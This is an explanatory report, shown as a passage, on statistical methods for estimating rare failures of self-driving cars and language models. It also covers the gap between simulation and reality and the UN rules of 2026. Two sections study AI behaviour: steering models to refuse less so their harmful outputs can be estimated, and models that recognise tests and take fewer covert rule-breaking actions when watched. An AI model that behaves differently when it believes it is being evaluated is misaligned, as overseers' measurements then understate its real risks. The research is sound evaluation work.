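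The cut-in example works because every crash follows a cut-in and the tester knows how common cut-ins are. Suppose instead that the car has a second fault, which makes it crash once in a million runs without any cut-in. The true crash rate is then two per million. Runs without a cut-in have a weight of about 2, because they occur about half as often in the tests as in reality.

| Situation | True crashes per million runs | What 10,000 altered runs show |
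|---|---|---|
| Every crash follows a cut-in; half the runs have one | 1 | About 1 |
| Second fault; half the runs have a cut-in | 2 | About 1 in 99.5% of experiments, about 200 in the rest |
| Second fault; every run has a cut-in | 2 | About 1, however many runs she adds |
| No second fault, but cut-ins are four times as common as she assumed | 4 | About 1 |

The second row shows the effect of uneven weights. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many experiments is correct, but the tester runs only one. She will almost certainly miss the second fault, report half the true rate, and calculate an error of about 10% from the crashes she saw. In one experiment out of 200, a single crash with a weight of 2 will far outweigh the hundred others combined.

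In the third row, the altered traffic leaves out every run without a cut-in, although the car can fail in some of them. Importance sampling requires *Q* to be above zero wherever a real failure is possible, and here it is zero for all of those runs. The design still looks better than the sound one because it produces 200 crashes instead of 100, which reduces the apparent error to 7%.

The operational profile in the last row is wrong. As with the pedestrian detector and the autumn fog, more runs don't help, but the tester can recalculate the result once she learns the true share of cut-ins. She has to get that share from data on real roads, because simulated crashes contain no information about it.

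A published failure rate is hard to judge unless the study also reports how much the importance weights vary and where the traffic model came from. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that those rates reflect the real world.

Another technique, subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose one run in ten brings the car within ten metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those brings it within six metres, and so on, with a collision at the sixth stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a collision probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the tester needs 6,000 runs to estimate it with an error of about 23%. Each stage starts from situations reached in the previous one, so the method can miss a failure that isn't preceded by a near miss.

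### Dense reinforcement learning

A tester can alter one cut-in by hand, but not a drive in which dozens of vehicles each make ten decisions a second. The weight of a whole run is the product, over all these decisions, of each decision's real probability divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If the altered traffic makes each of 100 decisions twice as likely as in reality, the weight is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, and slightly different runs have very different weights.

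*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) deals with this by altering the simulated traffic as little as possible. The traffic follows a model fitted to recorded driving. When a crash is possible, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles keep their natural behaviour, so their decisions contribute a ratio of exactly 1.

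Training that network is difficult because most driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues cut the uneventful moments and joined the rest, which is what they mean by "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned from the remaining steps how to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data failed.

To estimate the crash rate, they rewarded the network for reducing the estimate's variance, because the number of crashes is a poor measure of progress. In one variant of the training, the crash rate rose steadily, but the resulting estimate of the car's real crash rate was too low.

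The main simulation covered 400 metres of two-lane highway. In natural traffic, the simulated car crashed 1.58 times per ten million runs. Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% interval of plus or minus 30%, which takes (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes and therefore 1.9 × 10^8 natural runs. In the altered traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs. Because these crashes had unequal weights, the team needed about 290 of them, roughly ten times as many as with equal weights, but this still took only 9.1 × 10^4 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer than in natural traffic. As a check, they also simulated 234 million natural runs, and the weighted results agreed with these on the crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes.

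They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving system Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual. A computer fed them into the car's software, and the car braked and swerved in response.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
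| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The claimed speed-up of 10^3 to 10^5 comes from this comparison. The simulated results are well supported, but the figures for the tracks are weaker because checking them would require driving a car 25 million times, which is not feasible. The method varied only the roads and the moving vehicles, not the weather, so the estimates do not cover failures such as a camera failing in low sun.

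### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Several of the same researchers have since built the method into an independent assessment that treats the car as a black box. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of driving-licence exercises with a "Driving Intelligence Test", which estimates the crash rate by importance sampling.

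Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how people cause them, so much of the researchers' work concerns the traffic model, which includes human error. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers run the traffic, compare its mix of crash types with real statistics, and adjust the probability of each kind of error by a factor of between 0.5 and 2. They repeat this until the two match. The match is necessary but not sufficient, because two models can produce the same number of rear-end crashes between human drivers and still put an automated car, which brakes differently, in different kinds of danger.

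The program must also identify which moments are dangerous for the car under test. Since the car is a black box, the program uses a model of human driving in its place. This is reasonable as long as the car and human drivers have difficulty in the same situations. But Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A car that crashes where a human driver would have no trouble has the kind of fault shown in the second row of the cut-in table. The altered traffic does not make such crashes more common, and each one carries a large weight.

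*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results for Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software in the Lincoln. The software showed only six of the 14 basic driving skills and crashed 3.01 × 10^−3 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also found unsafe scenarios that nobody had listed.

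Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a system this unsafe, because plain sampling would reach 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles, or 1,300 hours at 25 mph. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports about 3,500 runs in 936 hours, or 16 minutes per run. The result is useful to anyone considering Autoware for public roads, but it does not show how accurate the method would be for a car that crashes less often than human drivers do.

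### Rare outputs of language models

Language models raise the same problem when they rarely give a harmful answer to a given question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

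To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they alter the model instead of its surroundings. They add a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both models assign a probability to any text they generate, so the weights can be computed exactly. For a fixed question, the method needs no traffic model.

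A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often but makes their weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first part of the answer, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimate. Their results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

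Their smallest estimates are far too small for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm. They also depend on a second AI model that decides which answers are harmful. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, false flags will outnumber harmful answers by about 100 to one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address the lack of confirmation in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change the model's weights directly, and test their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, including some as rare as one in a billion.

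### Extrapolating from observed extremes

All these estimates require at least some observed failures. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, can give an estimate even when no failures have been observed. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three known distributions, whatever the rest of the data looks like. An analyst can fit the appropriate distribution to the highest observed values and extrapolate to higher ones.

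Suppose a car passes a pedestrian with less than 2 seconds to spare once in 100 crossings, less than 1.5 seconds once in 1,000, and less than 1 second once in 10,000. Each half-second reduction in the margin is ten times rarer. If this pattern continues to a margin of zero, the car will hit a pedestrian once in a million crossings. An analyst can make this estimate from perhaps 100,000 crossings, without having seen a collision.

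The calculation assumes that collisions are an extreme form of the near misses. If the detector also fails completely for one pedestrian in 100,000, and the car hits her, the true collision rate is about 11 per million. These extra collisions can't be predicted from the near misses, which come from late braking, because the car never brakes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extrapolation to predict how a language model will behave after release, when it receives far more prompts than anyone can test. For each test prompt, they measured the probability *p* that the model produces a given harmful output. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will probably look safe in a test, but *p* still shows how close it came. The method has four steps:

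1. Measure *p* for 100 to 1,000 test prompts.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release. The score at that point gives the probability for the worst prompt out of *n*.

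Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every further factor of ten, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of 10^−2 and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10^−1. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the initial estimates. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 10^−5 instead, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 would fall from 10% to about 1%.

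Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Anthropic's models with prompts that asked for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and in one case up to 500,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

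| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method forecast too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, which is an advantage in safety work because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

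The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. Widely used models receive billions of prompts a day, six orders of magnitude more than the largest test set, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and their forecasts were accurate. But they used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated by a factor of little more than two.

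Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They expect past use to be a fair guide for many risks, but note that attackers adapt to the model. Differences that look harmless can also matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to get round the safeguards, and one rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3.

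## When simulation results hold in the real world

Importance sampling can estimate a crash rate of one in a million to within 10%, but that rate applies to a simulated car in simulated traffic. Whether a real car would crash as often depends on how the simulator differs from the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the difference can mislead testers. A simulator that is less demanding than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence. Simulators can also produce failures that never happen on the road, leading engineers to look for faults the car doesn't have.

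### From software to the road

Testers usually begin with a software-only simulation and replace its models with real parts step by step. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the software-only step for a self-parking car developed in the European research project FOCETA. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and it drives to a parking bay at up to 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h). In the main test scenario, two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces. The nearer one hides the other, who then steps in front of the car.

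A commercial simulator generates the car park, the people and the camera images. A learned detector turns the images into a list of objects. Conventional software plans the path and triggers emergency braking, a second learned component keeps the car on the path, and a mathematical model calculates how the car moves. The table shows what would become real if the same system were tested higher up the ladder.

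| Step | What is real | What is modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Camera images, the car's motion, the car park, the people |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the car's own computer | The same |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, moving on an empty site | Camera images of the car park and the people |
| Mixed reality | The car, its camera and the car park | The people, whom a program draws into the camera's images |
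| Test track | The car, its camera and a closed car park | The people, with dummies in their place |
| Public trial | Everything | Nothing |

Engineers use these names loosely, so a report of a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test should still list which parts were real.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on the claim being tested. FOCETA requires braking at 7 m/s², which stops the car from top speed in 0.56 metres. If the real brakes were 20% weaker than the modelled ones, the car would need another 14 centimetres to stop. But if the real detector took one second longer than the simulated one to notice the hidden pedestrian, the car would travel another 2.8 metres. Errors in the images therefore matter much more here than errors in the brakes, and there is little evidence that the simulated images are realistic enough. Esen and Liao trained and tested the detector on pictures from the same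 simulator, so its score measures only how well it finds simulated pedestrians.

Moving from software to physical tests does not make every part of a test more realistic. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of an automated golf cart in software and then on rollers in a small room, where a printed panel stood in for the car ahead. The cart's detector often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. That was a fault of the test room, but the room also exposed a weakness in the cart, which stopped completely after a single false reading that something was too close. Neither problem had appeared in the software-only tests.

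Catapult's *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), written for the British transport ministry, proposed that testers check real sensors at a proving ground, check the planner's decisions in a simulated copy of that ground, and then drive the car on the real ground. Because the sensors are tested separately, the simulator doesn't have to imitate a camera. However, this approach assumes that the simulated tests give the planner the same kinds of error that the real sensors make.

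### Sensors, physics and other people

A simulation can differ from reality in its sensor models, its vehicle physics or the behaviour of other road users. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separates the effects of the first two, using a small indoor car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. The study tested an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and a modular system that found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor. The table shows the number of runs in which the car left the lane or hit something.

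| System and track | Software only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed reality | Real car, real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The software-only tests missed the modular system's failures and made the end-to-end system fail on a layout that it handled perfectly in reality. The end-to-end network was trained on real photographs, so the simulated images were probably too different from its training data.

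To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception. The simulator's physics was also wrong. With the same steering commands, the simulated car turned with a radius of about one metre in either direction, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. That error didn't cause these failures, but it might matter more for a full-size car at speed on a wet road. These results also come from a small number of runs.

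The obstacles in this experiment stood still, so the experiment could not measure errors in how a simulator models other people's behaviour. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car under test. If that car brakes harder than the recorded car did, the replayed car behind it stays on its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would have braked.

Simulated drivers that react to other vehicles avoid this problem, but testers have to check that they react like people. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded ones on time to collision, acceleration and relative speed. A good match would show that the simulated drivers behave normally in ordinary traffic. It would be weaker evidence about how they behave in the last two seconds before a crash, which recordings seldom contain.

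### The same cases in a simulator and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether simulated failures recur with a full-size car. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and ran Baidu's Apollo 3.5 driving software in it. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when she set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this threshold leaves 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

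About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues picked two unsafe cases, three marginal ones and two clearly safe ones. They repeated each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in the track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
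| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one collision, while 14 of the other 15 runs were safe. If the simulation and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than 1 in 100. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests. If 2% of cases were unsafe on the track, as in simulation, eight runs picked at random would have had an 85% chance of all being safe. Track tests are also laborious, since eight people needed half a day just to set up the scenario.

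The simulator did much worse as a substitute for the track. In the third marginal case, it predicted a gap of almost six metres, but one track run came within two metres. Some of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the actual timing from the track. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or time. A path one metre off at a single point, or one second late throughout, scores 1. The simulated runs were 5 to 11 away from the real ones but only 1 to 4 from one another, so the dummy's timing was not the main problem.

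In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe track runs, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass her. When a car alternates like this, a small difference in timing can change the outcome, so a single simulated run is poor evidence of whether the scenario is safe or unsafe.

### When simulators disagree

Testers without a test track can at least compare simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system along the same 70 metres of curved road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When they searched with two simulators at once and favoured roads where the system failed in both,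 the share rose to 70%.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, and simulators can produce matching results because they leave out the same thing, such as glare from a wet road.

A high rate of agreement can also hide disagreement about failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in fast simulators with simplified sensing and motion, and again in detailed ones. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, about ten, and most of the disagreements were failures that the fast simulator missed.

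The choice of simulator can greatly affect a search for failures. In a scenario where another vehicle cuts in, six searches in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each with half as many tests.

*SimFusion* uses both simulators. A program learns to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will agree, and sends the scenario to the fast one only if the predicted chance of agreement is high. In the same time, this found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. The method is good for finding faults but poor for establishing that there are none. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed simulator for one driving system and 16% for the other.

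Results can also vary within one simulator. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with identical inputs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in the widely used simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. The causes include varying computing times and communication delays, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). The golf cart's simulator completed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the lag accumulated.

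Suppose a car fails in 30% of the runs of one concrete scenario. If developers run the test once before a software update and once after it, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that a failure turns into a pass even though the update changed nothing. Repeating the test 20 times would give a rough failure probability instead of a misleading pass or fail result. Some teams discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did, but this may remove the cases in which the car is closest to the boundary between passing and failing.

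### Simulators that learn from recordings

A world model is a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate what a car's cameras would show next, depending on how the car moves. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked one by giving a planner real and generated images of the same moments. The positions the planner chose for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

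This is close agreement, but a median doesn't measure the worst frames, and the 1% could include the moments that matter most. The check is also possible only along the route the recording car took, because once the simulated car leaves it, there is no real picture to compare with the generated one. The other road users in these simulations replay their recorded paths.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares results from a world model with tests of real vehicles. Both ranked six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in the same order. The correlation was −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because higher scores went with fewer errors. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the lane-change correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. Even a perfect correlation would support only a ranking, because a simulator that showed exactly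 half of every version's real failures would rank them all correctly but make each look twice as safe as it is.

Whether results hold also depends on how a test scores the software. Some tests only compare the path the software plans with the path a human driver took, without letting the software drive. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between such scores and results from a simulator in which the software does drive. Scores from its own method, which tests the software from generated viewpoints near the recorded path, correlated strongly with those results. The reference was again a simulator, so the paper did not measure how well either kind of score predicts driving on real roads.

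### Comparing failure rates

Credibility assessment means deciding whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues advise testers to ask both how much they can trust the simulator and how much they need to. Most research is narrower. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or detection results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or handed back control.

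Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion that concerns the failure rate directly, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets it if

P(|simulated rate − road rate| < ε) > 1 − α

where both rates are estimates from tests, ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. In their example, ε is 0.02, or two percentage points, and the required confidence is 0.95. A "failure" is a near-miss. The car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones.

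1. The estimated rates are 17/500 = 3.4% on the road and 45/2,000 = 2.25% in simulation, a difference of 1.15 points.
2. The variance of each estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which gives 6.57 × 10⁻⁵ for the road and 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulator. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.0088 or 0.88 points.
3. With samples this large, the difference is approximately normal. A difference of zero is well inside the limits of plus and minus two points, but the estimate of 1.15 is only about one standard deviation from the nearer limit.
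4. The share of the normal curve between the limits is 0.83, so the simulator fails.

Zhao and colleagues first try more simulation. With 102 near-misses in 4,000 runs, the confidence rises to 0.91, mostly because the simulated rate happens to be higher, at 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of runs would have raised the confidence only to 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. They then suppose that engineers improve the simulator and get 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%. The confidence is now just over 0.95, and the simulator passes.

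The criterion is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose a car crashes in one road scenario out of 1,000, and a bad simulator never shows a crash. There is a 61% chance that 500 road scenarios will also contain no crash. Both estimated crash rates are then zero, so the formula gives a variance of zero and the simulator passes with complete confidence, however small ε is. If one crash occurs, the rates differ by 0.2 percentage points, well within a tolerance of two points. Yet 500 road scenarios without a crash show only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%, which is six times the actual 0.1%.

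Zhao and colleagues recognise this, and say testers would also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and its development. They leave a method for combining that evidence with the test results to future work. They also note that different failures can produce similar rates. A simulator could pass even if all its near-misses involved lorries while all those on the road involved cyclists.

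### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

A tester can learn more from the same 500 road scenarios by recreating each of them in the simulator and comparing the results pair by pair. The pairs then correct the result of a much larger simulation:

corrected rate = simulated rate in many scenarios + average of (road result − simulated result) over the pairs

A result is 1 for a near-miss and 0 otherwise. The simulator's bias appears in both terms and cancels if the pairs and the large simulation both follow the operational profile. Statisticians call this technique a control variate.

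The next table extends the example with invented numbers. Two simulators each show 15 near-misses in the 500 paired scenarios and a near-miss rate of 2.9% in 50,000 others. They differ only in which near-misses they reproduce.

| Evidence | Real near-misses reproduced | False near-misses | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tests alone | | | 3.4% | ±1.6 points |
| With the better simulator | 12 of 17 | 3 | 3.3% | ±1.1 points |
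| With the worse simulator | 5 of 17 | 10 | 3.3% | ±1.8 points |

With the better simulator, the 500 road scenarios are as informative as about 1,000 would be on their own. The worse simulator adds more noise than information, so the tester would get a better estimate without it. Both simulators have the same overall rate, so comparing overall rates can't distinguish them. To guard against a bad simulator, the tester can multiply both simulated terms by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well the pairs agree. A weight of 0 leaves only the road result.

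The method depends on observing real failures. If none of the 500 road scenarios or their simulated copies ends in a crash, the correction is zero and the simulator's failure rate remains unverified. One workaround is to correct a continuous measure that every test provides, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian.

In the track runs of Fremont and colleagues, the car stayed on average about 1.5 metres farther from the dummy than in the simulator. Adding 1.5 metres to every simulated distance would lift both unsafe cases above the 2.5-metre limit, even though the car was unsafe in five of the eight track runs of those cases. A useful correction has to include the spread of the real results around the simulated ones as well as the average difference. It may also need new pairs of simulated and real runs after a software update, since the new version could be sensitive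 to different faults in the simulator.

### When the system recognises a test

Pairing works for a car because the car does not distinguish the test from the other half of the pair. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools, may be able to identify the test from the text it reads. For example, an invented company with three employees and an unprotected password file looks like a test to a person, and a model may also recognize it as one.

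In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

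A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not behave differently if it does. But Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. They also found evidence that this awareness helped cause the better behaviour.

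Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never breaks the rule when it recognises a test. It will then break the rule in 0.2% of tests. In 10,000 tests, the testers will see about 20 violations and report a rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%. Running more tests won't correct this error. Importance weights won't either, because they correct for how often a situation arises, and here the agent behaves differently in the same situation. Testers can build tests from records of real tasks and measure how accurately the agent tells the two apart, but low accuracy shows only that it did not recognise those particular tests when asked.

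## Combining the evidence and checking assumptions after release

A claim about a rare failure usually needs evidence from simulation, track tests and road driving. For example, a car driving on freeways sometimes meets a lane closure that is missing from its map. Its developers want to claim that it enters such a closed lane no more than once in 10 million km. To show this with 95% confidence from road driving alone, they would need 30 million km in which the car never enters one.

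They need much less driving if they split the claim in two. They assume that the car meets an unmapped closure at most once per 10,000 km, and then try to show that it enters at most one in 1,000 of the closures it meets. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one entry per 10 million km. The table uses invented results to show how the evidence might look.

| Source | Result | What it contributes | What would defeat it |
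|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 failures in 10,000 varied closures | A failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for the simulated car | Evidence that simulated cones are easier to detect than real ones |
| Track | No failures in 60 closures, each copied in the simulator | A check that the real car detects cones at the distances the simulator predicts | A run at dusk in which the real car detects the cones 40 metres later than the simulated one |
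| Public road | 18 unmapped closures in 300,000 km, no failures | The frequency of closures, at most 0.9 per 10,000 km with 95% confidence, and examples of what they look like | A closure marked in a way that nobody simulated, or a rise in the frequency |

The track runs alone show only that the car fails at fewer than 5% of closures, and the road driving shows only that it fails at fewer than 15%. Neither limit is close to the claimed one in 1,000, so the claim depends on the simulator, and the track runs serve to check the simulator.

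Splitting the claim also means that the doubts about each part add up. The argument now holds only if closures are as rare as assumed, the simulated car fails as rarely as measured, and the simulator matches reality. If the developers give each of these conditions a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The simulations and track tests may also miss the same failures. If the developers modelled the simulated cones on the ones at their track, neither set of tests will show how the car responds to a closure marked with plastic barrels.

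When developers find a defeater, they can look for evidence that it is mistaken, change the car, or narrow the claim. After the run at dusk, for instance, they might repeat the simulations with every cone detected 40 metres later. If the car still avoids nearly all the closures, the claim stands. Otherwise, they can keep the car off freeways at dusk until they have improved the detector. Dismissing the run as an outlier would also require evidence.

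### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum of vehicle regulators adopted two sets of rules that require manufacturers to argue in this way. UN Regulation No. 185 is designed for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

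Neither is in general force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected this to take about a month. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned that they had six months to object to Regulation 185, and that it would fail if more than a fifth of them did. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. Transport Canada's *United Nations global technical regulation automated driving systems* says Canada must develop national rules based on it. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

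*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, sets out the main duties under the draft global regulation. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the closed-lane claim.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What this could mean for closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run procedures for managing safety from development until after deployment, with regular internal and external audits | Decide in advance who can take the fleet off freeways, and on what evidence |
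| Test environments | Test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible and its limits understood | Compare the track runs with their simulated copies |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk within its described ODD | Present the split claim, its assumptions and its defeaters |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Monitor the cars, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use the findings to revise the list of hazards | Count closures as well as entries into closed lanes |

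The cars must also carry a recorder for safety-related data. Regulators can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

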